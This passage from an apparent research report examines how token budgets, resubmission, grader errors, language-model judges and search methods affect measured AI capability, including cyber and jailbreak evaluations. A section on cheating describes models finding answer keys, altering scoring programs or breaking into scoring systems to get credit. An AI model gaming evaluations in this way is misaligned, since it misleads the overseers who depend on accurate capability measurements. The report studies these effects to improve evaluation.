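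Models also differed widely on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, with a spread of more than 10 points around each average. Only 12 problems came from FrontierMath, so one or two could shift its result noticeably.

The starting budget matters just as much. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this research, reports that performance on the two software benchmarks improved by about 25% when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. This is consistent with the tiny gains in the table, because the typical budgets there already covered most of the range in which extra tokens help.

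### Cyber tasks at larger budgets

On the cyber tasks, even the large budgets were often too small to show where the models would stop improving. All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag suite at the cap of 50 million tokens, as were three of the five on The Last Ones at 100 million (GPT-5.1 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4). McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as still improving if its score rose by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling of the budget. This is a low bar, since a gain of 0.3 points over that doubling would meet it.

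The two models that levelled off on The Last Ones probably did so for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have run out of steps it could complete, while a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. The earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint, which AISI evaluated in April, was still improving at 100 million tokens.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports an earlier experiment with Irregular, gives a better sense of the size of the gains. About 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. With a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which many attackers could easily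 afford. There were enough attempts to show the trend but too few to estimate the success rates precisely.

A small token budget distorts measured success rates most on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled human would need, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones, which would take a human 20 hours, on fewer than 30 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million tokens per attempt, an evaluator could have run these models hundreds of times and recorded a success rate of zero.

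The token cap also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI measures a model's 80% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on its cyber suite, the estimate rose from about 2 hours at AISI's usual 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million. The suite's longest task took 12 hours when AISI published its earlier trend, so the 14-hour figure probably involves some extrapolation. Across models from the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

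The trend is steeper because newer models make better use of long attempts. McFadyen and colleagues found that later models solved more of the capture-the-flag tasks, solved them more consistently, and used fewer tokens per solution. Two models may therefore have similar scores on a small budget but very different scores on a large one. The researchers advise evaluators to report scores across a range of budgets instead of at a single cap.

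### Submitting again, with and without the answer key

Models in the main experiment could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. After each unsuccessful or unmarked submission, the model received a standard prompt to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. To avoid endless loops, the software ended an attempt when another language model judged three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent.

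Resubmission raised the share of attempts with a correct answer on all five benchmarks. Averaged over the two feedback conditions, the gain over the first submission was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, at 17.3 points, and smallest on FrontierMath, at 6.4. The gain was 10.4 points on TerminalBench and about 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath and HealthBench, 90% of the gain came within three submissions, while on Humanity's Last Exam it took 12 or 13 submissions to reach that share.

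Oracle feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Resubmission added 25.2 percentage points when the model learned whether each answer was correct and 9.3 when it did not. The published gains and ratios imply that the success rate rose from about 24% on the first submission in both conditions to about 50% with feedback and 33% without.

Feedback could raise scores even if it didn't hint at the right answer. Without feedback, 98% of attempts on Humanity's Last Exam ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. Telling the model that this answer is wrong gives it a reason to try another. The test excluded multiple-choice questions, so models couldn't work through listed options, but many of the remaining questions presumably had only a few plausible answers.

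The effect was smaller elsewhere. Resubmission on SWE-Bench Pro added 16.0 points with oracle feedback and 12.7 without. McFadyen and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of feedback on eventual success for the other three benchmarks. This may be because a model working on code or mathematics can run programs to check much of its own work, though that wouldn't explain HealthBench, where it had no tools.

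Someone who asks a model an open scientific question usually has no answer key and may not learn that an answer is wrong until an experiment fails. The 50% result on Humanity's Last Exam therefore applies to a user with unusually good information about which answers are correct.

The 33% result also overstates how often most users would succeed, because the researchers gave an attempt full credit if any of its submissions was correct, with or without feedback. An attempt that produces a wrong answer, then a right one, then a wrong one counts as a success, although a person who took the final answer would be misled. Removing the feedback keeps the answer key from the model, but the grader still uses the key to find the best submission.

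McFadyen and colleagues tested how much this rule mattered by rescoring the attempts without feedback, counting only the first submission or only the last. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. The researchers report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a correct solution kept it. That can be true only when the last submission is counted, because the success rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 12.7 points after the first. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose the submission recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, so part of the drop may come from poor selection that a user could fix.

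### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens can use them all on one attempt or split them among ten attempts of 1 million each. One long attempt lets the model build on its earlier work, while separate attempts let it start over, which helps when a bad early decision would otherwise spoil the rest.

Suppose a task takes any model at least 3 million tokens to complete. Ten attempts of 1 million tokens each will all fail, while a single attempt of 10 million may succeed. Suppose another task takes only 500,000 tokens, but the model picks a workable approach 20% of the time and never switches from its first choice. One long attempt succeeds 20% of the time, while ten short attempts include at least one success 89% of the time.

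McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt that had the entire budget with ten attempts that each had a tenth of it. Instead of running new attempts, they cut their recorded ones short and estimated the chance that at least one of the ten would succeed.

| Benchmark | One full-length attempt | At least one success in ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten attempts pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
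| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

A model can answer the questions in the top two benchmarks without tools, so even a short attempt is usually long enough. In the other three, the model has to run commands or programs, and splitting the budget across attempts too early leaves each one unfinished, so a single long attempt did better at smaller total budgets.

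Newer models gained less from splitting the budget across several attempts on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the six models, including the two newest, did better with a single long attempt even at the full budget. Those models seem better at recovering from mistakes, so starting over helps them less.

The ten-attempt figures measure coverage, and half of the attempts had oracle feedback. Grading errors don't seem to explain the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, since a check against two stronger judges found only one wrongly accepted answer among 2,186 incorrect submissions.

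The HealthBench gain deserves less trust. McFadyen and colleagues turned its continuous scores into passes and failures by splitting them at the median, 0.38, so about half of single attempts pass by construction. The judge's scores were also noisy, with an error standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. When only one attempt in ten has to pass, overly generous errors raise the success rate and overly harsh ones hardly lower it. The researchers argue that the errors cancel because they go equally in both directions, but that applies to averages.

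Later work suggests that the best split often lies between one long session and many short ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested ways to divide up to 100 million tokens among sessions of the model Kimi K2.7. One session was best at small budgets, but the model's progress began to slow after about 38 million tokens, which suggested dividing the full 100 million into three sessions. Three sessions scored 264 Elo points above one long session and 355 above ten short ones. On the usual Elo scale, these leads correspond to winning about 82% and 89% of head-to-head comparisons.

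*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) found a similar slowdown in agents working for hours. On a machine-learning task, the average score rose only from 52.0 to 52.7 when a session lasted 12 hours instead of 6. The extra six hours would have had to add about 3.4 points to be worthwhile, so it was better to run more six-hour agents and keep the best result. *WybeCoder* (2026), which tests models on writing formally verified programs, suggests that whether more steps or more attempts work better may depend on a model's post-training.

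For pass-or-fail tasks, Irregular's measure of cost per success is a practical way to choose between short and long attempts. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If short attempts cost $5 and succeed 10% of the time, and long ones cost $10 and succeed 15% of the time, a success costs $50 with short attempts and about $67 with long ones. An attacker who can retry freely should therefore prefer short attempts.

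AISI and Irregular calculated this cost at different budgets on their harder cyber tasks. It fell at first, because very short attempts rarely succeeded, then rose as more of the extra tokens went to attempts that had already gone wrong. An attacker who can recognise success and start again would do best to stop each attempt near the budget where the cost is lowest. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model can succeed at all may need a larger budget, because some of the hardest tasks were first solved only late in a long attempt.

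## When are the extra successes false?

The accuracy of a coverage figure depends on the grader. If the grader wrongly accepts 1 in 100 failed attempts, an average success rate of 30% hardly changes. But when real successes are rare and the evaluator counts a task as solved if any attempt is accepted, the same error rate can produce most of the recorded successes.

### A 1% error over a hundred attempts

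Suppose a model succeeds in 0.1% of its attempts at a task, and the grader accepts every real success and 1% of the failures. An attempt then passes the grader with probability 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.01099, or about 1.1%. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts passes is 1 − (1 − 0.01099)^100, or 67%. True coverage, the chance that at least one of the 100 attempts really succeeds, is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%.

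On average, the 100 attempts include one false success and 0.1 real successes. The first accepted attempt is a real success only 9% of the time. The last column of the table differs slightly because it also accounts for the chance that the grader accepts nothing.

| Attempts | Record shows a success | True coverage | Person ends up with a real success by taking the first accepted attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
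| 1 | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 67% | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.1% |

With more attempts, the gap between recorded and true coverage grows from 1 percentage point to 57, then shrinks to 37 as the model starts to produce real successes. The relative error is largest with a single attempt, where recorded coverage is eleven times true coverage. More attempts therefore don't always make the record less accurate, but they help very little if a person needs one working answer and has only this grader to find it.

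Multiplying the number of attempts by the false-positive rate gives a quick upper limit on how much false successes can raise a task's recorded success rate. At a 1% false-positive rate, the limit is 10 percentage points for ten attempts and 100 points for a hundred, which is too high to be informative.

These figures assume that the grader is equally likely to accept any failed attempt by mistake. Suppose instead that one task in a 100-task benchmark has a broken test that accepts everything, while the other 99 have perfect tests. The average false-positive rate is still 1%, but a model with no ability would get credit for only one task, however many attempts it made. If the errors were spread evenly, it would get credit for about 63 tasks after 100 attempts at each. The average false-positive rate alone is therefore enough to calculate only the worst case, in which errors are spread evenly.

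### The ceiling on accepted attempts

The 9% comes from a general formula. Let t be the share of real successes that the grader accepts, and f the false-positive rate. Out of many attempts, a fraction p succeed and the grader accepts t of those, so accepted real successes make up pt of all attempts. A fraction 1 − p fail and the grader accepts f of those, which adds (1 − p)f. The share of accepted attempts that are real is therefore

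pt/(pt + (1 − p)f)

In the example, this is 0.001/0.01099, or 9.1%.

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. The thousandth attempt has the same chances as the first, so extra attempts add real and false successes in the same proportion. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the chance of ending up with a real success is this ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^n, where s is the chance that the grader accepts any one attempt. As n grows, the second factor approaches 1 and only the ceiling is left. (Iyengar's proof is for a person who picks at random among the accepted attempts, but taking the first one gives the same result.)

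The evaluator needs a better grader or a better model to raise the ceiling. For the first accepted attempt to be real half the time, f would have to fall to about 0.1%, the same as p. For it to be real 90% of the time, the grader could accept only about one failure in 9,000. The original grader, which accepts 1% of failures, would be good enough for a task that the model solves 30% of the time, because 98% of accepted attempts would be real.

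A second grader is likely to help less than its error rate suggests, because graders tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. By contrast, if the second grader also had a 1% false-positive rate and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, requiring both to accept would cut f to 0.01% and raise the ceiling to 91%.

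Taking a majority vote among judges can even lower the ceiling. Suppose half of all answers are right and a judge accepts each right answer 95% of the time. It always rejects four-fifths of the wrong answers, but accepts each of the rest 70% of the time. With one verdict per answer, 87% of accepted answers are right, so the ceiling is 87%. With a majority of three verdicts, 99% of right answers are accepted, but so are 16% of wrong ones, up from 14%, and the ceiling falls to 86%. With very many verdicts, it falls to 83%.

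In general, voting lowers the ceiling when it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. Iyengar found that real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

### Weak tests in software benchmarks

Extra attempts can lower the share of accepted answers that are right across a set of tasks. Suppose a model solves one task half the time and can't solve another, and the grader accepts 1% of wrong answers. After one attempt at each task, about 97% of accepted answers are right. If the model instead keeps trying each task until the grader accepts an answer, up to 100 attempts, the share falls to about 61%. The model usually finishes the first task within a few attempts, and after that any new acceptance is a false one on the second task.

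Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in practice. They had models write solutions to short programming problems from two benchmarks, with at least 200 samples per problem on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. The benchmarks' ordinary tests were the selector, and much more thorough tests, run on the accepted solutions, were the grader.

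One problem was to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model's code also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the ordinary tests contained only whole numbers.

The share of false successes rose with the number of attempts, because the problems still unsolved were the hard ones. The researchers scored each real success as 1 and each false one as −4, and subtracted nothing for computation. The best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, and it was zero when the penalty for a false success was large enough.

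How well this carries over to misuse depends on how much a false success sets someone back. The setback is small for an exploit they can test on their own machine and large for a laboratory protocol.

In this study, weaker models also had a larger share of wrong answers among their accepted solutions. For some of them, accepted solutions were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of attempts could have closed the gap. The models are old now, but the same ceiling applies to any pair of models.

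On the same two benchmarks and on CodeContests, Iyengar found that the false-positive rate rises with a model's capability. This and the previous, seemingly opposite result can both be true, because the false-positive rate is the share of wrong solutions that pass the tests, while the previous result concerns the share of accepted solutions that are wrong. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 20% of its wrong solutions pass the tests, while a weak model is right 30% of the time and only 5% of its wrong solutions pass. About 2% of the strong model's accepted solutions are wrong, compared with about 10% of the weak model's. A false-positive rate measured on an old model's wrong solutions may therefore be too low for a more capable new model.

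Tests can also be flaky, giving different results when run again on the same solution. Brown and colleagues found flaky tests in 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite. Some of these tests occasionally rejected the benchmark's own reference solutions. In two problems, certain solutions passed or failed depending on the order in which Python listed the items of an unordered set. With 250 attempts per problem, a model has many chances to pass a flaky test by luck. But the results were similar without the affected problems, so flaky tests don't explain the large gain from repeated sampling on that benchmark.

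On CodeContests, the tests made the opposite error and rejected some correct solutions. Of 122 problems with known correct solutions in Python, 35 had at least one correct solution that failed the tests, often because the tests accepted only one of several valid outputs. This lowers t, so the recorded success rate may be too low. Repeated attempts partly offset this, since a later solution may happen to produce the expected output.

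### Language models as judges

When evaluators have no test to run, they often use another language model to judge the answer. Most of the evidence on how well such judges work under repeated sampling comes from jailbreak research, which measures how often a model produces a harmful answer instead of refusing.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) collected 100 answers from Llama 2-7B to each of 50 requests that it should refuse. A request counted as a success if any of its answers passed the evaluator. The success rate was 100% with a keyword check, which passed any answer without a listed refusal phrase. It was 80% with a trained classifier and 50% with a stricter judge, a Qwen3 model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. One author read the answers informally and put the rate at about 42%.

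In the same study, all three evaluators had given 0% when the model answered each request only once, but they differed by 50 percentage points on the best of 100 answers. A low error rate is enough to explain this. If 5% of answers avoided the listed phrases, there would be about an 8% chance that none of fifty single answers did so, but a hundred answers to one request would almost certainly include at least one that did.

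The 50% may not be the true rate, because the researchers had not validated the Qwen3 judge for this use. The keyword check detects only the absence of a refusal, and some of the answers it passed were incoherent.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. It used the labels to calculate the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful, and multiplied each method's reported success rate by it. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported rate came last after this correction. That method also relied most on drawing large numbers of samples.

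This was a single case, and the correction can be too large. Multiplying by precision makes sense when each request has one flagged answer, but when a request has several, the chance that at least one is really harmful is higher than the precision of each.

The paper's title refers to the finding that four other judges did only slightly better than chance. The researchers tested them on a balanced set of answers that the first judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Accuracy over all answers would presumably be higher. The first judge's precision is also unclear, because the published counts imply that 22% of the flagged answers were actually harmful, while the percentages printed beside them put the figure at 78%. The lower figure fits better with the paper's remark that labels became rarer as severity rose.

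Even the corrected rates don't measure dangerous capability. The labellers marked an answer as harmful if the model went along with the request, even if the information was wrong or wouldn't have worked.

Judge error can affect results from repeated sampling less than results from single attempts. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) had two people check 400 answers that the judge had flagged. The judge's precision was 59% for single attempts and 54% for repeated-sampling runs with only one flagged answer. But most repeated-sampling runs had several flagged answers, which often made their results less sensitive to judge error. If the errors were independent, three flagged answers at 54% precision would include at least one real success about 90% of the time.

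These studies probably disagree because they differ in how often the model really succeeds. If it succeeds fairly often, a hundred attempts will contain several real successes, and one mistake by the judge won't change the outcome. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, most of the answers the judge accepts will be wrong. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities are often close to the second case, because they are looking for tasks a model can barely do.

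### Lucky guesses

A grader that checks only the final answer will also accept a correct guess. On a question with four options, blind guessing has a 94% chance of producing at least one correct answer in ten independent attempts.

Lucky guesses seem to be rare on maths problems without listed options. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that led Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answers marked correct on school-level maths problems. They judged 96 valid and 6 invalid. The other three were for a problem with a mistake in its answer key, so the model got credit for matching a wrong answer. The larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave that answer in 10,000 attempts, so it was scored as failing the problem.

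The sample was small, with only 15 chains from problems the model solved less than 10% of the time. But one of those problems had the bad answer key, so when a model nearly always fails a task, its few successes deserve the closest reading.

### Cheating

A model cheats when it gets credit without doing what the task is meant to test, for example by finding the answer key or changing the scoring program. This is a false success for the evaluation's purposes, but it differs from an ordinary grading error because once the model has found a way to cheat, the grader may accept the result every time.

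An any-success rule is especially vulnerable to false successes. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 1% of attempts and cheats successfully in another 4%. Over 50 attempts, the chance of recording at least one success is 92%, while the chance of at least one honest success is about 39%.

Even an evaluator who detects every cheating attempt has to decide how to score them. In 100 attempts, a model might succeed honestly 20 times, cheat 30 times and fail 50 times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 29% if the evaluator leaves those attempts out, and 50% if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving the cheating attempts out assumes that the model would otherwise have succeeded in them as often as in the rest, which is doubtful if models cheat mainly when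 they are stuck. The evaluator could also rerun the cheating attempts.

METR's June 2026 estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at a 50% success rate depended heavily on how cheating was counted. The estimate was 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours under an intermediate treatment, and over 270 hours with cheating counted as success. METR did not consider the estimates robust, and the roughly 24-fold difference between the lowest and highest supports that judgment.

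In a cyber evaluation, cheating can be hard to distinguish from success. An agent that breaks into the scoring system has shown some skill at breaking into systems, and real intruders also use unintended routes. An evaluator might reasonably record the break-in as evidence of a capability, but not as a solution to the task.

### Correcting a success rate for grader error

If the evaluator knows t and f, they can work back from the observed rate to the true one. The observed rate, the share of attempts that the grader accepts, is pt + (1 − p)f. Solving for p gives

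p = (observed rate − f)/(t − f)

In the first example, the observed rate is 1.099%, so p = (0.01099 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01) = 0.1%, which is correct. The evaluator can then calculate coverage from p.

The correction has to use the rate per attempt. Putting the 67% for a hundred attempts into the formula would give 66.6% and remove almost none of the error.

When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on f, and an error in f of a tenth of a percentage point can change the result from no capability to a worrying one. If the true false-positive rate were 0.9% instead of 1%, the same observed rate would give p = 0.2% and a coverage of 18% over 100 attempts. If it were 1.1%, p would come out slightly negative, and the best estimate would be that the model can't do the task.

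Evaluators rarely know f that precisely. Suppose the grader accepts ten of 1,000 known failures. The 95% confidence interval for f then runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and corrected coverage could be anywhere from zero to 46%. That range leaves out uncertainty in the observed rate, which would be very large with only 100 attempts. Evaluators would need about 38,000 known failures to estimate f to within 0.1 percentage points.

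The same 1,000 failures would be plenty for a task that the model solves 30% of the time, because the corrected rate would lie between about 29% and 30%.

The correction also becomes unreliable when the grader accepts real successes and failures at nearly the same rate. If it accepts 60% of real successes and 50% of failures, the evaluator divides by the difference, 0.1, so an error of 1 percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of 10 points in p.

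### Checking the accepted attempts

When successes are rare, it's usually better to check the accepted attempts by hand than to correct the total. In the first example, 100 attempts produce about one accepted attempt on average, so a person can read them all. The share of attempts confirmed as successes is a direct estimate of pt, which can be made without knowing f. Since t can't exceed 1, this estimate doesn't overstate p on average.

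The reader needs the full transcript to tell whether the model worked out its answer, guessed it, or found it in a file it should not have opened. For code and exploits, rerunning the result on a fresh copy of the environment catches flaky passes, but if the test itself has a consistent flaw, the same wrong solution will pass every time.

Human checkers also make mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reviewed 90 of its outside labellers' judgements and agreed with 95% of them. That is good enough for most purposes, but if a checker wrongly confirms 5% of false successes and only 9 in 100 accepted attempts are real successes, about a third of the confirmed successes will be false. A second reader is worthwhile when a decision depends on one or two confirmed cases.

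To check whether the grader rejects successful attempts, the evaluator has to read a sample of the rejected attempts or run the grader on solutions known to be correct, as Brown and colleagues did with CodeContests.

Known-failure controls test whether the grader accepts failed attempts. The evaluator gives the grader attempts that can't have succeeded, such as attempts to exploit a copy of the program with the flaw fixed. Any attempt the grader accepts is a false success.

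These controls should go through the same procedure as the real attempts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the whole process of selecting and combining answers, because a grader that looks accurate on single answers may not be accurate on the best of many. A grader with a 1% false-positive rate will make no mistakes on 100 single failures about 37% of the time. Running 100 attempts on each of 100 control tasks would reveal the problem, because the grader would mark about 63 of the tasks as solved.

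The controls also have to resemble the model's real failures. Empty files and answers to unrelated questions are too easy to reject. Failures that nearly work matter most, and a capable model produces more of them.

Collecting several accepted attempts, instead of stopping at the first, makes the hand check much more informative. If 9% of accepted attempts are real, checking one reveals little, but a set of 25 will include at least one real success about 91% of the time. Collecting 25 would take roughly 2,300 attempts, but a person would have to read only the accepted ones. If all 25 are false, real successes probably make up less than 9% of accepted attempts, and there may be none.

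This works only if the accepted attempts differ from one another. If all 25 exploit the same hole in the test, they are one false success repeated 25 times, and the next step is to fix the test and rerun the attempts.

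## Why can searching for more probable text give worse answers?

A perfect grader doesn't help if the selector chooses the wrong answer. The selector that takes the least work to use is the model's own probability for each text, because it requires no tests or judge. In machine translation, where researchers have studied the question closely, a more thorough search for probable text often finds worse translations, and a search that is certain to find the most probable translation often returns no text at all.

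### How an empty answer can win

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 20 tokens long, including the marker that ends it, and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.75. Since a text's probability is the product of its token probabilities, the whole answer has a probability of 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. Suppose the model also gives the end marker a 1% probability as the first token, which would make the answer empty. The empty answer is then about three times as probable as the correct one, even though the model gave the correct token the highest probability at every step.

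If someone draws 1,000 answers at random, about 10 will be empty and about 3 will match the correct answer word for word. The other 987 or so will be different texts, many of which may be correct answers worded differently. Ordinary sampling therefore almost never returns an empty answer.

A narrow beam also avoids the empty answer. If five tokens are more probable than the end marker at the first step, a beam of width 5 drops the empty answer immediately and can't return to it.

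A beam of width 100 is certain to keep the empty answer, which has a probability of 1%. The probabilities of all the candidates at any stage add up to at most 1, so at most 98 others can each be above 1%. After 16 tokens, the correct answer is still slightly more probable than the empty one, at just over 1%. The next token lowers its probability to 0.75%, while the empty answer stays at 1% because it is already finished. The search returns the empty answer unless another complete answer has a probability above 1%.

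Every extra token lowers the product, so short answers have an advantage. Small errors in the token probabilities also multiply. If the model had given each correct token a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.75, the correct answer would have had a probability of 1.2%, and the search would have chosen it.

### Badly calibrated tokens

One cause is poor calibration. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the tokens it predicts with a probability of 0.8 are right.

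Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, give a two-token example in which the correct text is "That's awesome". For the first token, the model gives "That's" a probability of 0.6 and "It's" 0.4, when the right values would be 0.7 and 0.3. It then gives "awesome" 0.6 after "That's", and "ok" 0.91 after "It's". Multiplying these gives "It's ok" a probability of 0.364 and "That's awesome" 0.36, so a search for the most probable text returns the wrong answer.

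A beam of width 1 keeps "That's" and finds the correct text, "That's awesome", with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A beam of width 2 also keeps "It's" and returns "It's ok", with probability 0.4 × 0.91 = 0.364. With the right probabilities for the first token, "That's awesome" would have had probability 0.42 and "It's ok" 0.27. The error in the first token's probabilities didn't change which token was more probable, so it didn't affect the result until the search was wide enough to compare complete texts.

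Kumar and Sarawagi found that all six translation models they tested were miscalibrated, and five of them were overconfident. Calibration was especially poor for the end-of-sentence marker. When one English–German model predicted this marker with 90–95% confidence, the sentence ended there only 60% of the time.

### Probable but untypical answers

The most probable text can be a poor answer even when the model is perfectly calibrated. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but that sequence is extremely unlikely to occur. Any particular sequence with 60 heads is less probable, but there are so many of them that real sequences nearly always have about 60 heads. A search for the most probable sequence would therefore return all heads, which is not how the coin typically lands.

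When there are many good ways to say something, a model divides its probability among them, and a less representative sentence can rank first. *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (Borgeaud and Emerson, 2020) compares this to vote splitting in an election, where similar candidates divide their supporters and an unpopular one wins. The paper shows ten captions that a model proposed for one photograph. The top caption, about a couple of people on a bench, had a probability of 0.23%. Eight of the other nine mentioned a man, and those eight together had 0.49%. All ten combined had only 0.8%, so even the top caption is a poor guide to what the model would usually write.

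Mistakes in the training data can have the same effect. If one in every thousand example translations is blank by accident, a calibrated model will give the blank translation a probability of 0.1%. A good 20-token translation, with a probability of 0.70 for each token, has a total probability of only about 0.08%. The blank is then the most probable output, even though the model has learned its data correctly.

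Better calibration can therefore fix the "It's ok" example, but it can't fix the coin or the blank translation.

### Wide beams in machine translation

Researchers ran into this problem when neural networks replaced older translation systems, in which a wider beam usually helped or at least did no harm. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested neural systems on eight language pairs and found that in almost all cases quality fell once the beam passed a certain width. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. Quality fell mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations.

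*Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (Yang, Huang and Ma, 2018) traced the shortening to two effects. A wider beam explores more candidates, so it finds an end marker earlier. The short candidates it finds then rank higher because their scores are products of fewer probabilities. The older systems were less prone to this because they stopped only after covering the entire input.

BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality, makes the loss look somewhat larger. It scores translations from 0 to 100 by comparing their word sequences with those in human reference translations. If the output is shorter than the reference, BLEU multiplies the score by e^(1 − 1/r), where r is the output's length divided by the reference's. At r = 0.87, the ratio Yang and colleagues measured for their standard system, this lowers the score by about 14%. Some of that penalty is justified, since a translation that is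 much too short must have left something out.

Beam search can miss the most probable translation, so these results did not show what an exact search would find. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) used an exact search. Adding a token can only lower a text's probability, so the search could discard any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far. It found the most probable translation of every sentence in a test set of 2,169.

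| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam width 1 | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Beam search did well because it failed to find these empty translations. Even at width 100, which took ten times as long as width 10, it missed the most probable translation for 54% of the sentences. The problem was worst for long sentences, where the most probable translation was empty for almost all of those over 40 tokens. A larger and better model still gave the empty translation the highest probability for 26% of the sentences.

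Stahlberg and Byrne also ran the exact search on about half of the test set while forcing each translation to be the same length as the one from beam search. Both methods then scored 37.0. In this experiment, at least, nearly all the harm from searching harder came from the length of the translations.

Quality falls further as the beam gets wider. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, measured 36.4 BLEU at width 5 on English–French translation, 32.8 at width 100 and 14.7 at width 500. They argue that narrow beams work well because they rarely accept a very improbable token to get highly probable ones later.

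In the 20-token example, the empty answer has a negative log-probability of 4.6, all from one step, while the correct answer has 5.8, or 0.29 per step. Lower is better, so the empty answer wins. If each step's value is squared before adding, the correct answer wins, with a total of 1.7 against 21. Meister and colleagues added similar penalties to the search, and most of the loss in quality at large beam widths disappeared.

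A wider search can also make answers worse for reasons other than length. In *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation*, Yang, Lee and Tadepalli (2024) studied a model that sometimes translated into the wrong language. When the beam width increased from 5 to 20, the share of German-to-French outputs in the wrong language rose from 23% to 41%, and BLEU fell from 17.3 to 14.3.

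In one example, the model should have translated a French sentence into German. The first token of an English version had a probability of only about 3%, but the rest of the English sentence was easy to predict. With a beam width of 5, the search dropped the English version early. With a width of 20, the search kept it, and it finished with a higher probability than the German translation. As with the empty answer, one improbable step was followed by very probable ones, but here the output was a sentence of normal length.

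### What random samples showed

The exact-search result could mean that the models were bad, or only that their most probable outputs were bad. To find out which, Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, randomly sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence from models for three language pairs, in both directions.

Empty translations were rare among the samples. Depending on the model and the test set, 3% to 33% of sentences had at least one among their 1,000 samples, and those sentences averaged only 1.2 empty translations each. The samples also matched the human translations fairly well in length and word choice, while the beam search outputs were usually too short.

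The models spread their probability over so many translations that, on text from outside the training data, the 1,000 samples together covered less than 10% of the total probability for German–English and less than 1% for the language pairs with little training data. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the most probable translation is close to arbitrary. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) accepts this but looks for another explanation of bad outputs, since an output can be rare without being bad.

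A single random sample was still worse than beam search at a well-chosen width. On the outside text, samples had an average METEOR quality score of 22.4, while beam search scored 28.6. When the researchers used the reference translation to pick the best of 30 samples, the average rose to 32.0. The samples included good translations, but the model's own probability was a poor way to find them.

Translation quality is a matter of degree, and the reference translation served as an answer key, so this result is an upper limit on what a person could get by choosing among the samples. But an evaluator who measures coverage wants to know that upper limit.

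### Tasks with few good answers

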